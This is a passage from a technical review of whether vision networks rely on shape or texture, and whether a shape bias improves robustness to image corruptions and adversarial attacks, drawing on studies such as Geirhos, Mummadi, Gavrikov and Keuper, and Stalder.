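| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 77.8% | 75.0% |

SigLIP and the transformer trained with labels have similar ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. The best networks scored nearly as high as people who saw each image for 750 milliseconds.

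To see how DINOv2 recognises the animals, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the image could exchange information inside the network. When each patch could use only patches within one or two steps of it, performance dropped sharply, especially when they restricted the middle layers. Blocking only those nearby patches instead had little effect. This supports the view that the score measures how much a network combines information from distant parts of an object.

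Shape bias correlates only moderately with the configural score (0.64 across the 86 networks). Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only a network's strongest responses all raised shape bias but barely changed the configural score. These methods may mainly reduce a network's use of texture, or improve its recognition of local contours, without teaching it to recognise whole objects.

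A low configural score still doesn't show that a network uses texture instead. The score requires naming both animals in a pair correctly, so a network that recognised 41% of the individual images, independently of each other, would get only about 17% of the pairs right. The images also look like paintings, which may put networks trained only on photographs at a disadvantage.

### Which claims survive

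Geirhos and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism. They acknowledged that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. They also counted small shapes within a repeating pattern as part of a texture, so some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape was texture by the original definition.

The best defence of the experiment is that it tested all the networks on the same images. When training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias, only the network had changed. Flaws in the test images can't produce such a difference on their own, though they can distort its size or make it unclear what the network has learned.

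People and standard ImageNet networks also differ in tests without cue conflict, such as those using silhouettes, line drawings or the texture filter. In the filter test, people chose from written names, so the icons can't explain that difference. None of the four critiques repeated the original conflict test on people with names instead of icons, so it is unknown how much the icons contributed to the difference in that test.

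This difference still holds for standard convolutional networks, but not for all networks. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, the CLIP transformer lost about as much accuracy as people did, and when they reduced texture, it lost only slightly more than people did.

Standard convolutional networks usually choose texture over shape when the texture covers the whole image, but this preference can disappear when the background is white. A shape bias of 22% therefore describes how ResNet-50 responds to one set of images and isn't a fixed property of the network.

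The evidence contradicts the claim that networks recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture. The standard ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when a filter removes about half of the texture, and it does badly when the texture remains but the parts are scrambled. It seems to rely on local detail, both texture and small pieces of shape, and to use the arrangement of parts much less than people do.

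## Shape bias, accuracy and robustness to image corruptions

Even an imperfect score could be worth raising if doing so made networks more robust. Geirhos and colleagues claimed this in the title of their 2018 paper, and the claim has led many researchers to look for ways of making networks use shape. For common corruptions such as noise and blur, the argument has three premises:

1. Training on stylised images raises a network's shape bias.
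2. Training on stylised images makes a network more robust to corruptions.
3. The higher shape bias causes the higher robustness.

Experiments support the first two claims, at least when the training also includes ordinary photographs. The third claim doesn't follow from them. Stylised training shows the network each kind of object with many different surfaces, and this variety might improve robustness directly. A higher shape bias would then be a side effect, and raising it in some other way would not improve robustness.

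Researchers can't set a network's shape bias directly, so they have to compare several kinds of training. If shape bias causes robustness, robustness should rise with shape bias whichever training method raises it. A good test would include training that raises shape bias without adding variety to the training data, and training that adds variety while leaving shape bias fairly low.

### Edge drawings, stylised photographs and blends

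Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tried both. They used 20 ImageNet classes with about 26,000 training photographs, and made several new versions of these:

- Edge drawings, which show an object's contours in black and white and contain no texture.
- Stylised photographs, repainted in the style of random paintings.
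- Stylised edges, which are edge drawings repainted in the same way.
- Blends, which average a stylised edge drawing with the original photograph.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each version, then continued training it on a mixture of that version and ordinary photographs. They trained another network first on edge drawings, then on stylised and ordinary photographs. All the networks had a standard accuracy of about 87%.

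The table gives the models' answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy under 15 corruptions. Mummadi and colleagues compared how many shape decisions the models made. The values in the shape bias column are calculated from those counts with the usual formula.

| Training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
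| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edges, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blends | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on stylised photographs added 23 shape decisions and 12.9 points of corruption accuracy. If the shape decisions had caused the improvement at a constant rate, each would have added about 0.56 points. Training on edge drawings added 35 shape decisions, which at that rate would have raised corruption accuracy to about 84%, but it fell to 62.0%. The network trained on edges and then on stylised photographs would have reached 93%, which is higher than its accuracy on undamaged photographs. The blends gave the highest corruption accuracy of all, although they added only 11 shape decisions, which would have predicted about 71%.

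The effect needn't be proportional, but it should go in the right direction. Repainting, by contrast, added 12.9 points for photographs and 9.8 points for edge drawings.

Part of the result depends on how one measures shape bias. The network trained on edges and then stylised photographs is the most shape-biased by number of shape decisions, but only fourth in robustness. The one trained on stylised photographs is the most shape-biased by the usual ratio, and second in robustness, although the difference between 93% and 94% is negligible with so few texture decisions. The edge drawings raised shape bias on either measure but lowered corruption accuracy, which is a problem for the causal claim. Mummadi and colleagues found the same in four other types of network, where corruption accuracy fell by 0.5 to 7 points.

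Edge drawings are an imperfect control. They look so unlike photographs that they harmed standard accuracy in the second stage of training, so Mummadi and colleagues gave them only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs in that stage, while stylised photographs kept their full weight. A network trained on edge drawings may also learn to rely on thin contours, which noise and blur can easily damage. Relying on an object's overall form might help more. The experiment shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough for robustness, but some ways of using shape could still contribute to it.

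Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training works as strong data augmentation. It varies the appearance of images a great deal while keeping them fairly close to real photographs. Consistent with this, taking styles from other training photographs worked almost as well as taking them from paintings, and blends of photographs and stylised edges worked best when neither dominated.

They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the parameters that rescale and shift its normalised features. Retraining these on blurred images raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43% to 77%. Retraining them on stylised images raised the number of shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had evidently already learned features useful for both tasks but gave them little weight, much as Hermann and colleagues had found for shape. The experiment doesn't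 show whether the same features helped in both cases.

### The same images with different labels

Another way to test the causal claim is to keep the images fixed and change what the network learns from them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, repainted training photographs with the textures of other training photographs. A chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon could then be labelled "chimpanzee", "lemon", or a mixture of the two:

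target = γ · shape label + (1 − γ) · texture label

With the usual setting, γ = 0.8, the target is 80% "chimpanzee" and 20% "lemon". The networks also trained on ordinary photographs, with separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image, as in AdvProp.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later measured the shape bias and corruption accuracy of ResNet-50s trained in these ways:

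| Labels for the repainted images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repainted images | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 24.3% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 27.9% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.4% |

Training on the repainted images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points when the labels followed shape, but barely improved robustness when they followed texture. Varied images are therefore not enough, and the network has to learn to give the same answer when an object's surface changes. This is better evidence for the causal claim than the original stylised training, because only the labels differed.

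But the augmentation account predicts the same result. Augmentation teaches a network to ignore an irrelevant feature by varying it while keeping the label fixed. Texture labels instead teach the network to ignore the object's outline. The improvement also came with a shape bias of only 28%, whereas the stylised-only network from the 2018 paper had a shape bias of 81% and was no more robust than an ordinary one.

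Using both shape and texture gave the best standard accuracy. Li, Yu and colleagues report that training with both labels raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50, from 78.0% to 78.9% for ResNet-101 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for ResNet-152. Shape labels alone didn't improve any of the three. Their method uses twice as many images per round of training, so they also trained ordinary networks for twice as long. The longer training helped only ResNet-152, which reached 79.1%, so the method itself probably added about 0.7 points there.

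Their result for texture labels alone is unclear. They list ResNet-50's accuracy as 77.4% but describe this as a loss of 0.6 points, and they can't both be right. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 75.3%, which suggests that accuracy fell.

Shape and texture help with different objects. In a test with 200 classes, a network trained on shape labels was good at recognising obelisks but bad at recognising fur coats. A network trained on texture labels was good at brain coral but bad at trolleybuses, whose sides may be covered with any advertisement. Combining the answers of a shape-trained and a texture-trained ResNet-50 gave 77.2% accuracy on the full ImageNet task, about the same as a single network trained on both labels.

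Mixed labels can improve training on their own. The common augmentation methods Mixup and CutMix combine pairs of images and their labels without separating shape from texture. Adding the shape-and-texture method to Mixup and CutMix still raised a larger network's accuracy by 0.6 and 0.7 points, respectively. Mixed labels therefore probably don't explain all of the method's gain, though these increases are small.

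### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

If shape bias were a major cause of robustness, it should help predict which networks are robust. Earlier comparisons often mixed different architectures, which could affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. The methods included data augmentation, adversarial training, learning without labels and modern training recipes, and none used images from outside ImageNet.

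They tested the networks in four ways:

- Ordinary accuracy, on the ImageNet test images, a relabelled version of them and a newer set.
- Robustness, on two sets of corrupted images and a set of unusually difficult photographs.
- Recognition of objects in other styles, such as sketches, cartoons and stylised images.
- Accuracy under a PGD attack with a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255.

Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with ordinary accuracy, with no major outliers. Among networks without adversarial training, it correlated moderately and positively with accuracy on images in other styles, but not significantly with robustness to corruptions. Shape bias plausibly helps with sketches because they lack the textures of photographs.

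Comparing individual networks shows that shape bias is a poor predictor of corruption robustness. DeepAugment and AugMix, listed in the table, augment the training data by distorting images in many ways.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Added noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 37.5% |
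| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| A modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |

The first three networks have almost the same shape bias, but their corruption accuracies differ by up to 22 points. The modern recipe gives a lower shape bias but much better robustness than ordinary training. On the unusually difficult photographs, only networks with a strong texture bias improved much.

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured the shape bias of the networks in the 2018 paper for which Geirhos and colleagues hadn't reported it. Training on stylised and ordinary images together gave a shape bias of about a third, and corruption accuracy rose to 46.9%. Fine-tuning this network on ordinary images lowered its shape bias to about 20%, the same as for ordinary training. So the fine-tuned network, the only one in that paper that gained ImageNet accuracy, seems to have had no higher shape bias than its baseline.

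For adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rose with shape bias and then fell, peaking at a shape bias of around 50%. The test attack used only small perturbations, which may explain much of this pattern. A network trained with perturbations of up to 1/255 had 72.0% standard accuracy and 66.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.5% and 52.6% for one trained at 8/255. The second network lost fewer points to the attack but still scored lower under it, mostly because its standard accuracy was lower.

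The study also measured two other ways networks differ from people: how well they classify images reduced to coarse or fine detail, and which sizes of detail they need, tested by adding noise at different scales. None of these properties predicted performance on all four groups of tests. Networks that could use very fine detail did better on every group except adversarial attacks, but even the best of them recognised only about 9% of images from fine detail alone.

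These are correlations, which Gavrikov and Keuper say neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. They also depend on the cue-conflict score. Kim and colleagues argue that unrecognisable cues in the test images help explain why studies disagree about whether shape or texture drives performance. In their test, more accurate ResNet-50s tended to recognise both cues better, so the negative correlation with ordinary accuracy doesn't mean recognising shapes makes a network less accurate.

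Researchers still use shape bias as a training goal. For example, *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) aims to improve corruption robustness with penalties based on image frequencies and on comparisons between images. To show that shape bias caused any improvement, researchers would have to compare the method with training that changes images just as much but doesn't favour shape.

### More data and better augmentation

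Many newer networks have both a higher shape bias and better robustness, but they also tend to have much more training data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. These included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise, blur or low contrast. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

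The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Fairly standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were far more accurate than those trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. They were also more accurate than a vision transformer trained on one million images, even though transformers generally had a higher shape bias. The best transformer, trained on 14 million images, had a higher average accuracy than people.

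More training data can improve performance without raising shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images and found a shape bias of 21%, the same as for ordinary training, although the network generally performed better. More data may improve performance partly by making the tests easier, because a huge collection of web images is likely to contain sketches and blurred or noisy photographs.

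Augmentation explains another apparent exception. Among eight networks that had learned without labels, only the three SimCLR networks were much more robust than usual to noise and low contrast. When Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues trained ordinary networks with SimCLR's augmentations, those networks were just as robust. Hermann and colleagues found that SimCLR's augmentations also raised shape bias, so the same augmentations can increase both robustness and shape bias.

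When a network was adversarially trained, stronger attacks during training raised its shape bias but made it do worse on randomly degraded images. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher shape bias generally improves robustness, although adversarial training changes much else about a network.

Even the models that matched people's accuracy made mistakes on different images than people did. These models probably became robust in a different way, so people's robustness and preference for shape are weak evidence that networks must prefer shape to be robust.

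### Tasks where texture or colour matters

Shape is an obvious cue for recognising a chair or a teapot, but some labels depend on other properties. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues also ran their cue-removal test on ResNet-50s trained on five medical datasets and five satellite and aerial datasets.

Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. Chest X-rays were the exception, since they have no colour. Reducing texture moderately lowered accuracy on images of tissue samples and blood cells, but had little effect on accuracy for skin lesions and retinal images. Networks for satellite images depended on both colour and texture, probably because colour helps to distinguish types of land. Disrupting shape also lowered accuracy on medical and satellite images, though less than on everyday photographs.

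Training that changes textures or colours at random could therefore remove the information that determines the label. In a 2022 study of skin lesions, cited by Burgert and colleagues, Adriano Lucieri and colleagues caution that pushing networks to rely on shape may be counterproductive in medicine. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise warn against assuming that ImageNet results apply to detecting melanoma.

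A network can rely on colour even if colour isn't a reliable sign of disease. Hospitals may stain tissue samples differently, for example, and a network that learned one hospital's colours could fail at another. Varying the colours during training might then improve robustness, but only if the variation stays within the range that different stains produce and doesn't hide the signs of disease.

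## Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Adversarial attacks are designed to fool a particular network, unlike corruptions such as noise or fog, so a preference for shape could help against attacks even if it doesn't help with corruptions. Adversarial training might make networks rely more on shape, but that wouldn't mean that relying on shape protects them from attacks. A network could use an object's outline and still detect the outline in a way that an attacker can disrupt.

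### What adversarially trained networks use

Gavrikov and Keuper found that adversarial training can raise a network's shape bias on cue-conflict images. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead damaged either the texture or the shape in test images. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, using nine kinds of adversarial training on each dataset.

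Adversarially trained networks are less accurate, which might by itself affect their performance on altered images. Zhang and Zhu therefore included an "underfit" network as a control, trained normally but about as inaccurate as the robust ones. They tested the networks on stylised images, shuffled patches and saturated images. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes faint texture but keeps strong contours. At saturation level p, a value v becomes ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p). Nothing changes at p = 2, but a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and almost 1 at p = 1,024.

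The table gives results for Caltech-256. In the last three columns, only images that the network labelled correctly before the alteration count.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, 8/255 (PGD) | Stylised | Saturated, p = 1,024 | Shuffled, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary, underfit | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
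| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

The saturated images give the clearest evidence, because accuracy on them rises steadily with the training budget, while the underfit network does hardly better than the ordinary one. The shuffling result is weaker evidence, because more than half of the drop from the ordinary network to the one trained at 8/255 also appears in the underfit network.

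Adversarial training raised accuracy on stylised images by only 3 to 6 points on Caltech-256. On Tiny ImageNet, training at 8/255 raised it from 7.3% to 18.8%, while the underfit network stayed at 7.2%. Stylised accuracy didn't track robustness, though. The Tiny ImageNet network trained at 1/255 reached almost the same stylised accuracy, 18.3%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.2%, compared with 14.3% for the network trained at 8/255. A network can therefore become less dependent on texture and still have almost no robustness at the usual budget of 8/255.

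Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, found a similar shift on the full ImageNet task. They trained a ResNet-50 on FGSM examples with ε = 0.005, slightly more than 1/255. Its standard accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.5%, while its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 6.9% to 11.1%. AlexNet's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose only from 4.2% to 5.1%. Both gains are small. The robust ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top five predictions for 21.9% of stylised images, compared with 79.0% for the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on such images.

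Itazuri and colleagues also applied two kinds of smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, which removes fine detail but keeps strong edges. After several passes of this filter, the robust networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones. Gaussian blur weakens strong edges too, and the ordinary networks remained more accurate on the blurred images.

In their last test, which reversed the images' colours, the robust ResNet-50 scored 23.3% and the ordinary one 32.4%. This doesn't fit a simple preference for shape, because reversing the colours leaves every outline in place. The robust network may depend on which side of an edge is lighter, or on the colours themselves. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training barely improved recognition of how an object's parts are arranged. Adversarial training seems to teach networks to rely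 more on strong edges, which is only one part of recognising shape.

### Why small changes damage fine patterns

At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Suppose the pixels in a patch of fur alternate between 0.48 and 0.52. The attacker can lower the bright ones to 0.489 and raise the dark ones to 0.511, which reverses the pattern. At the edge of the animal, the values might jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The attacker can only raise the 0.3 to 0.331 and lower the 0.7 to 0.669, so the outline remains easy to see.

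Faint texture is a natural example of a non-robust feature, and adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on it. Zhang and Zhu found signs of this when they removed either fine or coarse detail from Caltech-256 images. With only coarse detail left, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, while an ordinary network kept 15.8%. With only fine detail left, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%.

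However, the argument depends on contrast rather than on whether a feature is a shape or a texture. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but they survive the attack because their contrast is strong. A white cat on snow has a faint outline that the attacker can erase.

Large patterns are also vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker can brighten every pixel of a large region by 0.031, and averaging over the region doesn't cancel the change, just as averaging didn't help in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. Coarse patterns are safer than fine ones only because they usually have much more contrast in photographs.

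The argument also concerns the information that an attack leaves in the image, which may differ from the information the network uses. A network could recognise a cat by its contours but treat any jump in brightness above 0.02 as a contour. The real outline would survive an attack, but the attacker could draw false contours with a jump of up to 0.063 across any flat surface. This network would rely entirely on shape and still be fragile. Ignoring jumps below 0.1 would protect it from the false contours, but it would then miss the cat on snow, where the outline is fainter than that.

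Other threat models can reverse the argument. An attacker who slightly bends the image instead of changing pixel values moves the outlines and leaves most of the texture intact. Zhang and Zhu report that networks trained against such attacks were about as vulnerable to PGD as normally trained ones, and caution that what a network learns may depend heavily on the type of attack.

### Suppressing repetitive patches

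To test whether relying on shape protects a network from attacks, researchers have to increase that reliance without training on adversarial examples. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with InfoDrop, a form of dropout that targets texture. InfoDrop uses the fact that texture repeats. A patch of fur looks like the patches around it, whereas the tip of an ear doesn't.

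For each patch p, InfoDrop measures how surprising the patch is, given its neighbourhood:

information(p) = −log Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2h²) + constant

The sum runs over all patches p′ in the neighbourhood, including p itself, and h sets how similar two patches must be to count as alike. During training, the method sets some of a layer's outputs to zero, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(−information / T).

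In a neighbourhood of nine patches, a patch identical to the other eight has a sum of 9, and a patch unlike any of them has a sum of about 1. In each draw, the method is therefore nine times as likely to pick the repetitive patch as the dissimilar one when T = 1, and 81 times as likely when T = 0.5. A very large T makes all patches equally likely, which is ordinary dropout. After this training, the method removes the dropout and fine-tunes the network on ordinary images.

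Shi and colleagues used patch shuffling to check that the network relied more on shape. After a 4×4 shuffle, an ordinary network kept 93.0% of its accuracy and the InfoDrop network 79.9%. They then attacked CIFAR-10 networks using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
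| InfoDrop | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 86.62% | 82.03% | 77.44% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial and InfoDrop | 86.50% | 82.06% | 77.41% | 43.19% |

InfoDrop raised accuracy by about 4 points against very small perturbations. At the usual budget of 8/255, the model with InfoDrop correctly classified three of the 10,000 test images under attack, up from one without it. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack could only lower these figures.

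Combined with adversarial training, InfoDrop added 1.1 points at 8/255 and nothing at the smaller budgets. Shi and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs for this test, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Standard accuracy stayed 8 points below that of the ordinary network.

Work on shape bias also uses "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures rather than to adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues explain that they use the word this way in describing a ResNet-18 that they trained on ten ImageNet classes, keeping only the strongest responses in the network. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.4% on ordinary images and from 49.3% to 55.4% on stylised ones.

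### The level of detail that people and networks use

Shape and texture are hard to separate cleanly, so some researchers instead measure spatial frequency. This is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies form the coarse layout, and high frequencies form fine detail.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks need to recognise objects:

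1. Take an ImageNet photograph, convert it to greyscale and reduce its contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise that contains only a narrow band of frequencies. There are seven bands, each covering one octave, meaning a doubling of frequency.
3. Ask the person or network to choose among 16 categories.
4. For each band, find how much noise brings accuracy down to 50%.
5. Fit a bell curve to the results. Its width shows how wide a range of frequencies matters.

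People were sensitive to noise in a range only one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cycle covers 4 to 8 pixels. Earlier experiments had found an equally narrow range for reading letters. The networks' ranges were two to four times as wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to disturb people still disturbed the networks.

The width, centre and height of the curve together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias among the networks and 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training made networks more robust, but it also made the curve even wider, and so less like the human one. A network can therefore become more robust and more biased towards shape without processing images as people do.

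Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower ranges might be more robust, but adversarial training is a counterexample to any such simple rule. They measured robustness with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and the correlation might differ at ordinary budgets.

Neural guidance trains a network to classify images and also to match activity recorded from the human visual cortex. This makes networks more robust, especially when the recordings come from areas late in the visual pathway. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether these networks are more robust because they rely on different spatial frequencies.

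They attacked the guided networks and several controls and measured which frequencies the perturbations contained, since an attack should concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Networks were more robust when more of the perturbation lay in the human range, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for very low frequencies and −0.81 for the highest band.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour chosen frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one range intact and scrambled the positions of the light and dark waves at all other frequencies. Favouring the human range didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, despite the correlation of 0.98. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though it changed the networks' use of frequencies far more than neural guidance had. Most of the guided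 networks' robustness probably comes from something else they learned from the brain recordings, and their use of frequencies changed along with it.

### Smoothing away texture before classification

One can also remove faint texture from every image before the network receives it. The preprocessing that Stalder and colleagues added to robust CIFAR-10 networks does this with a bilateral filter, which they chose partly because it preserves shapes. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

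filtered value at p = (1/W) · Σ I(q) · G(distance from p to q) · G(|I(p) − I(q)|)

I(q) is the value of pixel q, each G is a bell curve, and W makes the weights add up to 1. The second bell curve gives little weight to neighbours with very different values. In most of the filter's passes, this curve has a width of 0.05, so in a greyscale image a neighbour that differs by 0.03 gets 84% of the full weight and one that differs by 0.3 gets almost none. The filter therefore smooths out faint patterns, including any faint perturbation, but keeps strong edges sharp.

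Stalder and colleagues first tested the filter and the added noise separately, on a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget was about 8/255. The last column gives results for an attack that averages over random draws of the noise.

| Preprocessing | Standard accuracy | Robust, 10-step attack | Robust, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
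| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

By itself, the filter lowered standard accuracy by 5.5 points and gave the network almost no protection against attacks. Smoothing doesn't undo some changes an attacker can make, such as brightening a whole region evenly. The filter did help when the images also contained noise.

Stalder and colleagues explain the combination of filter and noise geometrically. The filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, so it fails if the region of misclassified images has a thin branch that comes very close to the original. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which easily takes it out of a thin branch but not out of a thick region. An attack would have to overcome both the filter and the noise. They assume an ideal filter that leaves unaltered images unchanged, and they describe their conclusions about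 the shape of these regions as qualitative and untested.

The filter did better on a set of larger photographs in ten classes, with perturbations of about 4/255. It raised robust accuracy from 10.9% to 27.0% and lowered standard accuracy only from 87.9% to 86.7%. But noise alone gave 38.2% robust and 87.4% standard accuracy, and adding the filter to it brought no further gain.

Stalder and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 on a million synthetic images, with and without the full preprocessing. With the preprocessing, standard accuracy fell from 88.96% to 88.24%, while robust accuracy rose from 61.60% under AutoAttack to 67.2% under its averaging version. If the robust accuracy is right, the gain in robustness is worth the small loss in standard accuracy.

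The evaluation doesn't rule out a stronger attack adapted to the preprocessing. Stalder and colleagues designed an adapted attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. They argue that the noise averages to zero, so filtering the image without noise gives the true average output. This holds for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter isn't linear. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18, several times the filter's width of 0.05, so the filter treats a noisy image very differently from a clean one.

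TABPDA also takes only 10 steps, and it isn't a strong attack in general. On the ten-class photographs, it reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to 16.1%, while the standard 10-step attack reduced it to 10.9%. The preprocessing still improved robustness under TABPDA, but its large advantage at budgets beyond 8/255 disappeared. Stalder and colleagues conclude that the advantage at those larger budgets probably came from hiding useful gradients from the attacker. The gain at 8/255 may be real, but a longer attack that averages over many random draws could reduce it.

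### Shape and the loss of accuracy

Relying on shape seems to accompany the loss of accuracy rather than prevent it. In Zhang and Zhu's experiment, training with a larger perturbation budget made networks better at recognising saturated images and worse at recognising ordinary ones. Losing fine texture could explain part of the drop on ordinary images, because texture helps identify many objects. InfoDrop avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss but provided almost none of the robustness.

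Relying more on shape doesn't always improve accuracy, even without an attacker. Shi and colleagues varied the strength of InfoDrop in networks trained on photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and sketches. As the networks relied more on shape, accuracy on all three kinds of picture rose at first and then fell.

The contours that robust networks use can complement the features that ordinary networks use. Itazuri and colleagues joined pairs of ImageNet networks at the final layer and retrained them on ten datasets. Pairs of ordinary networks tended to do best on large images, and pairs of robust networks on small ones such as CIFAR-10, perhaps because small images contain little fine texture. Mixed pairs, with one network of each kind, came close to the better of these two pairings on every dataset. These gains are in standard accuracy, and an attacker could still target the ordinary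 network in a mixed pair.
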